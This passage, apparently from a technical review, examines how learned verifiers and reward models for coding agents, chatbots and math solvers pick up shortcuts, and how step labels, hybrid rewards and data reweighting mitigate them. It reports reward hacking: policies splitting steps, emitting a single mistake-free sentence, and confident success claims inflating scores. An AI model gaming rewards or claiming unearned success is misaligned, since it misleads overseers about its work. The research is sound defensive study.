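A longer version of the example, with four windows, makes the case less clear. One of the additional windows includes the output of the agent's own test script, which ran without errors and reported success for two inputs. This output is real evidence, but it was misleading here, presumably because the script didn't cover everything the project's tests checked. A human reviewer might have made the same mistake.

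Another reason for caution is that a transformer's embedding of each token also contains information from earlier tokens. The words "The fix works" come after the edits and the test output, so a verifier that attends to those words may be using information about the repair from those earlier tokens rather than relying on the claim itself.

A direct test would delete the agent's claims of success, or add them to failed attempts, and compare the scores. For an attempt like the SymPy one, a large drop after deleting "Great! The fix works" would show that the sentence had raised the score. The windows can help researchers choose what to edit, much as saliency maps helped to explain why robot arms were spinning. They can't help find a cue like general writing style, which isn't located in any one part of the text.

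### Combining the verifier with tests

A confident summary cannot affect the score from a verifier that runs the code, but this kind of verifier has other weaknesses. Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write new tests for each bug and ranked the attempts by how many tests they passed. This method chose a correct attempt for 43.7% of tasks, about as many as the learned verifier. For most tasks, less than 20% of the tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. Incorrect patches passed a few tests that correct ones failed.

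Their hybrid verifier combines the two methods. It keeps only the n attempts that the learned verifier considers most likely to succeed, and gives each of them

score = (number of new tests passed) + (learned probability of success)

It also uses the project's existing tests to filter out attempts that break features that used to work.

Suppose n is 2 and three attempts have learned probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. They pass six, eight and nine of the new tests, respectively. The third attempt is eliminated even though it passes the most tests, and the second beats the first by 8.7 to 6.9. If the first had also passed eight tests, it would have won by 8.9 to 8.7, because the learned probability breaks ties.

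The hybrid verifier chose a correct attempt for 51.0% of tasks. It did so for 49.8% without the limit to the top n attempts, and for 47.4% with only the existing tests.

This design limits the damage a shortcut can do. Among the top n attempts, a confident message can break a tie but cannot make up for a failed test. The message could still lift a bad attempt into the top n and push out a good one, and the tests could not bring the good one back. The improvement doesn't prove that the learned verifier relied on a shortcut, since combining two imperfect verifiers often helps when they make different mistakes.

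### Later verifiers

Shum and colleagues evaluated their verifier, SWE-RM, mainly by its scores and its effect on agents. They compared it with older verifiers by having each choose from 32 attempts by a newer agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which solved 51.6% of tasks with a single attempt. DeepSWE's learned verifier is an improved version of the one by Jain and colleagues. Calibration error is the average gap between a verifier's scores and actual success rates.

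| Verifier | AUROC | Calibration error | Success rate of the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE, learned part | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The verifier by Pan and colleagues had nearly the same AUROC as SWE-RM but was no better than taking a single attempt. This may be because the AUROC pools attempts at all 500 tasks, so a verifier can score well by recognising easy tasks. For example, if an agent solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a verifier that gives every attempt at an easy task the same high score and every attempt at a hard task the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90. But it can't choose between attempts at the same task.

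Shum and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result. The older verifiers may also have been unable to read enough of each attempt. Most accept no more than 32,000 tokens. In a test of SWE-RM's context length, only 12.5% of attempts fitted within that limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 256,000 tokens, the success rate of the chosen attempts rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

They also used SWE-RM to train agents, which is a more severe test for shortcuts. With s for the verifier's score between 0 and 1, their hybrid reward was

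- 1 + s if the attempt passed the tests
- s if it finished but failed the tests
- s − 0.5 if it did not finish

A failed attempt scores at most 1 and a successful one scores at least 1, so persuasive writing can never make a failure score higher than a success. It can still make one failure score up to 1 point higher than another. Agents trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for agents trained on the test results alone.

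Training on SWE-RM's scores alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later. On four other benchmarks, these agents did about as well as those trained on test results. On tasks in several programming languages, for example, they scored 33.0% against 33.3%. With a poorly calibrated verifier as the reward, the result on the same benchmark was only 21.0%. If SWE-RM had given a large bonus for confident claims, its agents would probably have learned to make them and done worse. These results suggest that an episode-level label does not inevitably lead to a shortcut that ruins training, though they do not show which cues either verifier used.

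Some newer verifiers concentrate on the patch. The one in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) reasons about a patch and reached 72.2% accuracy on patches from four agents. The paper argues that going beyond a yes or no reduces the risk of reward hacking. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that is itself an agent but evaluates patches without running them.

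A verifier that isn't given the trajectory can't be influenced by the agent's closing message, although confident comments in the code could still affect it. It also lacks the output of the agent's tests, and in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, removing the trajectory hurt performance more than removing the agent's thoughts.

### Attention in preference models

For chatbots, the main concern has been that reward models pay too little attention to the conversation that an answer belongs to. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. They measured how its attention was divided between the context (the conversation so far, including the latest question), the answer, and two markers that separate parts of the input. The ranges below cover seven groups of layers, with the five segments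 of the context added together:

| Part of the input | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Marker at the start | 33–49% |
| Context | 5–22% |
| Marker after the context | 27–40% |
| Answer | 6–20% |

In Dou and colleagues' measurements, the context as a whole received at least as much attention as the answer in six of the seven groups of layers. They conclude that the model attends too little to the context and relies mainly on the answer, but the context only looks neglected because they divided it into five segments and showed the attention to each one separately.

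Most of the attention went to the markers, which have no meaning of their own. The marker after the context can carry information from everything before it, so some of the attention to it may be indirect use of the context. The attention shares alone cannot show whether this happens.

Deleting text gives better evidence. Dou and colleagues gradually deleted the context from the beginning and measured how often the reward model still preferred the right answer. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 71.9% with half of it, 68.5% with the last tenth and 61.8% with the last 3%. They describe the small initial drop in accuracy as a sign that the model has learned a shortcut.

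Their own analysis suggests a less worrying explanation. The information needed to judge an answer is usually near the end of the context, with the latest question, and the deletions removed that part last. The context also matters less when both answers respond to the same question, as with the reward models for mathematics that Xu and colleagues tested.

The most convincing evidence of a fault comes from a few cases in which the researchers rewrote the context by hand so that a good answer no longer fit. The model still gave the answer a relatively high score. These cases show that the model can miss a relevant change, but not how often it does.

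### Does attention differ when the model is wrong?

Dou and colleagues also compared the model's attention in correct and incorrect judgements on a benchmark outside its training data. They report that the model attended more to the context when it judged correctly. However, their maps divide the attention within the context into ten shares that add up to about 1, so the maps show where in the context the attention went but not how much the context received in total. The last tenth of the context generally had a larger share in incorrect judgements than in correct ones.

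Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, found a similar pattern across the whole input. Attention built up steadily from the start of the conversation to the end of the answer in correct judgements, but rose abruptly towards the end in incorrect ones. Zang calls the underlying weakness "attention hacking" and attributes it partly to the design of current language models, in which each token can attend only to earlier tokens.

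That design still lets a reward model use the beginning of a conversation, because the last token, which determines the score, can attend to everything before it. The correlation may also be due to difficulty, since a harder comparison could affect both the model's attention and its accuracy.

Changing the attention during training is a stronger test than observing it. Dou and colleagues used a language model to mark the relevant segments of each context, then added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

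loss = −log σ(S(A) − S(B)) − (β/2)(Z(A) + Z(B)) + (γ/2)(J(A) + J(B))

Here Z is the average raw (pre-softmax) attention that the relevant tokens receive, and J measures how unevenly that attention is spread among them. The constants β and γ weight the two terms. Training therefore favours more attention to the relevant text but discourages the model from putting it all on a few words.

Average accuracy on data from other sources rose from 58.8% to 60.7%. Chatbots trained on the new reward model's scores wrote the better summary in 62% of comparisons with chatbots trained on the standard model's scores, and the worse summary in 29%. The gain in accuracy is small, but it suggests that attention has some influence on what a reward model learns. It doesn't show that the new model stopped using a particular shortcut.

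Zang trained a reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller language model that reads both answers together. Chatbots trained with this reward model won more comparisons than they lost against chatbots trained with a standard one.

Albuquerque and colleagues planted a confounder in slides and then checked whether attention revealed it, but Jain, Dou, Zang and their colleagues did not run this kind of test. For a coding agent, researchers could add a harmless sentence to 90% of the successful attempts in the training set and 10% of the failures, then train a verifier on them. Adding the sentence to new attempts and removing it again would show how much it changes the score. The researchers could then compare how often the attention windows contain the sentence when it changed the score and when it did not.

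A second version of the experiment could change the writing style of the whole attempt, a cue that attention windows would probably miss.

### Attention as a reward for single tokens

If attention showed which parts of an episode earned its score, developers could use it to turn one episode-level score into many smaller rewards. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for language models. They take the attention that the reward model's last token pays to each token of the answer, average it over the heads of the last layer, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. With R for the score of the whole answer and αᵢ for the weight of token i,

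reward for token i = β αᵢ R

and the last token also receives (1 − β)R. The constant β, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the score is spread out. If β is 1, an answer with a score of 5 and three parts with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 earns rewards of 1, 3.5 and 0.5.

Chan and colleagues prove that spreading the reward over an answer by attention weight does not change which policies are optimal, by treating it as a form of potential shaping. The result also follows from the fact that the weights add up to 1 and later rewards aren't discounted, so every complete answer earns the same total as before.

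The change can still affect how quickly a model learns. Chan and colleagues compared their method with giving the whole reward at the end and with spreading it evenly over the tokens. The table shows the average score during training:

| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
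| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention clearly helped with the film reviews, where the model reached the standard method's best score in less than half the steps. In dialogue, most of the improvement came from spreading the reward, whether or not attention was used to do it. For summaries, the differences were within the margin of error.

These scores come from the reward models themselves, so they would also rise if the language model were exploiting a shortcut more efficiently. An automated judge preferred the new method's dialogue answers to the standard method's in 69% of comparisons, which is better evidence of a real improvement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a language model exploit the reward model's mistakes more. They saw no sign of this but did not explore it fully.

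### When the attention rests on a shortcut

The proof that dividing the score leaves the optimal policies unchanged guarantees only that the division adds no new shortcuts, so any shortcut already in the reward model remains. If the model gives higher scores to attempts that contain "The fix works", an agent that learns to write that sentence will get more reward however the score is divided.

Dividing the score may, however, change how fast the agent learns to exploit the fault, because the training algorithm tends to give an action more credit for a reward that follows soon after than for a much later one. If the attention is on a confident remark in the middle of the attempt, a large reward follows the remark immediately, and the agent may learn sooner to repeat it. Little changes if the attention is on a closing message, because the reward would have arrived at the end anyway.

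The reward model for the film reviews classified sentiment as positive or negative, so a word like "great" deserved credit. In a bug repair, the same word does not indicate whether the code works.

Attention weights are also never negative, so all the rewards within an answer have the same sign. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because good and bad parts of an answer can both get a reward. In a reward model trained on preferences, even the shared sign is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Subtracting 8 from every score would turn the 5 in the earlier example into −3 and the three rewards into −0.6, −2.1 and −0.3. The part with the most attention would go from the largest reward to the largest penalty. The subtraction would not change the optimal policy, but it would reverse the hints about individual tokens.

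*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention without a separate reward model. A language model judges the quality of answers, and its attention while judging determines how much each token counts in preference training. The resulting models did better on three benchmarks of general instructions. As with Chan and colleagues' method, the weights are only as informative as the attention they come from. If the model attends to flattery while judging, the flattery will count for more in training, whether it appears in the preferred answer or the rejected one.

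## Do finer labels or broader data remove the shortcut?

Attention only roughly indicates which step earned an episode's score. A developer can instead pay people to label every step, or keep the episode-level labels and change the training examples.

### What a step label adds

In the earlier example with four kinds of step, a reward model could fit every return by giving all the credit to the test run. If a reviewer gives the edit a label of 1 and the test run a label of 0, that reward model is wrong on every successful training episode, and the developer can find this out without collecting new episodes.

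*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) argues that knowing where the mistake is matters most on hard problems. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a "failed" label adds little information. Suppose 90% of attempts fail, and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps. A "failed" label then gives log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and the location of the first mistake gives another log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

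A reward model trained on step labels can still rely on a cue that runs through the whole episode. Suppose 90% of agent A's steps are correct and 50% of agent B's, and their writing styles are recognisably different. A reward model that uses only style gives each of A's steps a probability of 0.9 and each of B's 0.5. Multiplied over ten steps, these become 0.35 and 0.001, so every attempt by A still outranks every attempt by B. The step labels do push the model to learn more than style, because style can't separate A's correct steps from its wrong ones, but style still helps predict whether a step is correct.

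Step labels can also inherit faults from the outcome. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that they mostly come either from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. To sample continuations, a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of correct results becomes the step's label. If six of eight continuations after an edit pass the tests, the edit gets 0.75. An edit that makes the tests pass without repairing the bug scores just as high. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), agents depend particularly on such estimates because it is rarely clear whether a single action was correct.

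Human labels are not fully independent of the outcome either, since Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *ScalePRM* with a language model as the labeller. They report that when the model was shown the answer, it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and reject sound steps in solutions that did not. A reward model trained on these labels reached an F1 of 66.4 for finding the first error. Without the answer, labels from a vote of 16 judgements on each step raised the F1 to 67.5, but labels from a single judgement lowered it to 63.9, so seeing the answer seems to have helped more than it hurt.

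### Outcome labels and step labels in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made an early comparison of outcome and process reward models on school mathematics. The outcome reward model learned to predict at every step whether the final answer would be right. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. The researchers used each reward model to select among 96 solutions and to choose the solutions or steps on which they retrained the language model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one faulty step.

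| Use of the reward model | Labels | Wrong answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Selection only | Step | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Retraining and selection | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Retraining and selection | Step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of label did about equally well. The differences in the last column are much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The process reward model also benefited from outcome labels, because its training started from the outcome model's parameters.

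The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They point out that faulty reasoning seldom reaches the right answer in mathematics, and warn that the result may not hold in other subjects. The result is still evidence against blaming the shortcut on coarse labels alone. A model can learn the intended features without step labels when those features are the easiest way to predict the outcome.

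Lightman and colleagues separated the coarseness of a label from its errors. They used a large process reward model as the judge and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

1. **Step labels:** the judge's verdict on each step up to the first mistake.
2. **Outcome labels from the judge:** a solution is correct only if the judge accepts every step.
3. **Outcome labels from the answer:** a solution is correct if its final answer is.

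The judge's outcome labels worked better than the answer check, which also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels from the same judge worked better still at every training set size, so the remaining advantage must come from knowing where the mistake was. The pathology studies lack such a clean comparison, but this one measured only how well each model selected the best of up to 500 solutions. The researchers did not plant a confounder or train a language model on the scores.

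Results from their larger models hint at a shortcut. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate at choosing solutions as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The process reward model did not have this problem. It also got 72.9% of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams correct, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model. But the two models were trained on different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Uesato and colleagues had found no clear trend by type of label when they moved to harder problems.

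### Training against step-level scores

Selection puts limited pressure on a reward model because the candidates already exist. Rahman and colleagues also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with three reward models, all built from the same base model and judgements. One gave only a verdict on the whole solution, another judged each step before giving its verdict, and the third also explained each judgement. The reward was always the final verdict.

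| Output of the reward model | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 33.5% |
| Step judgements, then verdict | 34.0% |
| Explained step judgements, then verdict | 41.1% |

Before this training, accuracy was 29.7%. Step judgements alone added half a point, less than one more correct answer on either of the two 30-question competitions would add to the average. The explanations added seven points. They may have made the reward model check the reasoning more carefully, or they may have just given it more computation.

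When the researchers put the step judgements directly into the reward, the language model found new ways to cheat. One formula was

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict, 0 or 1)

A failed solution with three correct steps out of four earns a reward of 0.30. Splitting the three correct steps into nine makes nine out of ten steps correct and raises the reward to 0.36, although the mathematics is no better. The language model learned to split steps this way. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, it merged whole solutions into a single step. Both tricks work only because the reward depends on the number of steps. A more careful formula, which reinforced correct steps only in successful attempts and penalised wrong steps only in failed ones, raised accuracy to 44.0%, but it too needed a penalty to stop the splitting.

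*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete failure. The researchers first edited solutions and measured how the scores from two process reward models, one from the Skywork series and one from the Qwen series, changed. Rephrasing or lengthening a solution usually moved the score by less than 0.1, so neither model had a strong preference for length. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork model's by only 0.15.

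They then trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with step-level scores as the only reward. With a Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had earned the reward, the researchers had the trained model solve new problems, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, but this doesn't show that it came from correct reasoning.

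Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording and saw the effect on the score, which is strong evidence that step-level scoring can reward style. Their evidence about accuracy is weaker because the language model was small and the problems were very hard, so even a perfect reward might have taught it little. They also did not train an outcome reward model for comparison.

With the Qwen reward model, the language model ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence received the maximum reward because the reward model scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence contains no mistake. Lightman and colleagues had seen something similar while collecting data. Solutions built one acceptable step at a time often got stuck in reasonable remarks that made little progress. A reward for making no mistakes also needs a check that the agent has finished the task.

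The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a subtler version, in which the reward model scores the steps as sound but they have no connection to the final answer. Step labels don't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance, but their results under optimisation are mixed, as were those of the frame-by-frame progress labels in the robots' video reward models.

### Region labels on slides

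In pathology, the equivalent of a step label is an outline around the tumour. Consider the earlier two-hospital experiment, with 75% of the cancer slides from hospital A and 75% of the benign slides from hospital B. Suppose tumour covers 10% of the tiles on each cancer slide.

| Label on each tile | Positive tiles at A | Positive tiles at B | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the slide | 75% | 25% | 9 |
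| From the tumour outline | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.2 |

The outlines weaken the link between stain and label, and the stain cannot separate tumour from healthy tissue on the same slide. Training on the outlines therefore gives a model a stronger incentive to use features of the cells. But a model that used only the stain would still rank A's slides above B's, with an AUROC of 0.75 under either kind of label. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that stains don't vary within a hospital, although real ones do.

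Song and colleagues cite a benchmark in which tile-level training and MIL performed similarly on a range of tasks, including distinguishing types of tumour. The benchmark measured ordinary performance and did not test resistance to a confounder. Song and colleagues expect MIL to become more common anyway, because outlining regions on thousands of slides takes too long and, for tasks such as predicting survival, pathologists have little idea which tiles to mark. A reviewer labelling the steps of a long coding episode faces much the same difficulty.

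### Giving less weight to suspicious examples

Some methods keep the coarse labels and change how the reward model learns from them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for preference pairs in which the model's choice depends on presentation:

1. Take the preferred answer in a pair and edit it with fixed rules. The rules remove formatting, shorten redundant text, replace confident or flattering phrases and delete repetition.
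2. Discard any edit that changes too much. In mathematics and code, for example, every number must survive.
3. During training, compute the margin m, which is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Compute it again as m′ with each edited answer in place of the preferred one.
4. Calculate the pair's sensitivity,

   s = (average of |m − m′|) + μ × (share of edits for which m′ is negative)

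   where μ sets the extra penalty for edits that reverse the preference.
5. Multiply the pair's Bradley-Terry loss by the weight w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If the margin is 1.0 and two edits change it to 0.9 and 0.5, the average shift is 0.3 and the weight is 0.7. If they change it to 0.3 and 0.1, the average shift is 0.8 and the weight falls to 0.2. After an initial period of ordinary training, the model recalculates the weights as it learns.

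With a reward model of 4 billion parameters, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0% to 73.1%. On the hardest level it rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is chance level. A model of 8 billion parameters improved from 72.2% to 74.2% overall, but hardly at all on RewardBench 2 (67.9% to 68.0%). When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training. Fixing the list of suspicious examples before training can therefore reduce accuracy, because the model has not yet learned which cues to rely on.

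Scores have no fixed scale, and the formula gives a pair the minimum weight when its margin drops from 5 to 4, even though the preference is hardly in doubt. Lowering the weights also doesn't help if every preferred answer has the cue, because the data then contain no better examples to learn from.

The rules cover only the kinds of cue specified in advance, so they would probably miss a cue such as the general style of one language model. The researchers tested the reward models only on benchmarks. They did not use the scores to train a language model or select its answers, so it is unknown whether the method would prevent the kind of substitution that followed the length penalty.

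### Answers from other prompts

*RRM* takes a different approach and adds training pairs in which the cue is no help. For each prompt, the method borrows the preferred and rejected answers of two other prompts chosen at random. Together with the original two, this makes six answers and 15 possible pairs, of which 14 are new. The labels follow simple rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original preference stands.
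- If only one belongs, it wins. There are eight such pairs.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie. There are six of these.

Suppose preferred answers often contain bold text. In the new pairs, an answer borrowed from another prompt loses to a plain answer that belongs to the prompt, even if the borrowed answer has bold text. Two borrowed answers tie regardless of bold text. A general bonus for bold text therefore increases the reward model's loss on these pairs. This works without anyone identifying the cue, as long as the cue doesn't depend on the prompt.

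The paper states that training on these pairs removes the influence of all such cues, but the labels don't guarantee this. A reward model could learn to score the answer that fits the prompt higher, and to count bold text only when both answers fit. This rule is consistent with every added label, but it keeps the shortcut in the comparisons that matter in use. Flattery that refers to the user's question is also a problem, because it helps make an answer fit the prompt.

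The method nevertheless seems to help in practice. The researchers started with 700,000 pairs and added the new ones on which their first reward model performed poorly, for a total of 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. They then used each reward model to label answers for preference training. The language model trained with the new reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 52.5% against GPT-4, compared with 33.5% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were about 29% shorter. Selecting the best of 64 answers gave a similar improvement, from 40.5% to 62.8%.

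They also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers. They trained both kinds of reward model, then added the phrase at random to new answers. When the reward models selected the best of eight or 64 answers, the one trained with borrowed answers was less likely to pick an answer with the phrase. This is more informative than a higher benchmark score because it tests a known shortcut under selection. However, the phrase was an easy case, since it had nothing to do with any prompt.

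For a coding agent, a developer could also pair each bug with attempts at other bugs, so that confident closing messages appear in both matched and mismatched pairs. But the verifier could predict most of the new labels by checking whether the file names match the project, so the added pairs would have to be ones it can't label that way.

### Choosing which episodes to compare

A developer can also collect comparisons that are more likely to break a misleading correlation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tests this in six small grid worlds. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so calm water predicts success in episodes where the agent goes straight to the goal. A reward model that learns this cue rewards the agent for standing still anywhere.

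The IMPEC method keeps a ranked list of episodes. It picks the new episode whose place in the ranking, once known, would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and asks the judge to compare it with episodes on the list until its place is clear. Finding a place among 30 episodes takes about five comparisons if each one rules out half of the remaining places. The method then uses the ranking to infer how the new episode compares with all the others.

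The researchers trained agents on the learned rewards, so they tested this remedy under optimisation. In a world with lava to avoid, the average return over five runs was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning, which failed completely in some runs. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, two runs failed with IMPEC and six without it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). Results were mixed when the researchers changed the environment between training and testing. IMPEC raised the return from 3.5 to 7.2 when the goal moved to unfamiliar places, but no method did well at finding a specified door.

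IMPEC was given no information about the water, but it can only choose among existing episodes, so some of them must show calm water away from the goal. Such episodes may also explain why more data helped here. Ordinary preference learning became as steady as IMPEC once it had 1,500 comparisons, ten times the number of random pairs that IMPEC used. In the grid world, the agent's position predicts the reward perfectly, and enough counterexamples reveal this, whereas more data could not correct the reliance on the word "fixed" in the earlier example.

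### Holding out whole agents

None of these results shows whether a reward model works on a source absent from its training data. Pathologists can check this for their own models by keeping all of a hospital's patients in one cross-validation fold. The following test for coding agents is a proposal that combines this method with the earlier evidence about verifiers.

Suppose a developer has 100 attempts by each of six agents on each of 12 software projects. Each agent and each project is a possible source of cues. The developer holds out two agents and four projects, which leaves 3,200 attempts by familiar agents on familiar projects. The developer uses a quarter of these as an ordinary test set and the rest as training data.

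| Test attempts | Number | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar agents, familiar projects | 800 | Poor learning in general |
| New agents, familiar projects | 1,600 | Reliance on agents' habits |
| Familiar agents, new projects | 1,600 | Reliance on features of projects |
| New agents, new projects | 800 | Either, or both |

Rotating the held-out groups lets the developer test the reward model on every agent and project. As with hospitals, the folds need similar success rates. The developer should also compute the AUROC separately for each bug and average the results, so that easy bugs do not inflate the score.

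The same design suits other reward models. For chatbots, the sources would be the language models that wrote the answers and the groups of people who judged them, as Verhoeven and colleagues recommend. *RRM*'s training data came from eight public collections, so a developer could train on seven and test on the eighth. For robots, the sources would be laboratories, camera positions and rooms.

This test requires naming the sources that might carry a cue, but not the cue itself. As with hospitals, a drop in performance does not prove that the verifier used a shortcut, since a new agent may make kinds of mistakes that were absent from the training data. A good result also does not rule out a cue that all the agents share. If all six tend to write "The fix works" after a successful repair, the phrase will predict success for the held-out agents too.

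An agent trained against the verifier is a new source of data, and the one most likely to break such a correlation. A developer could therefore train an agent briefly, check a sample of its attempts by hand, and recalculate the AUROC on that sample before continuing.
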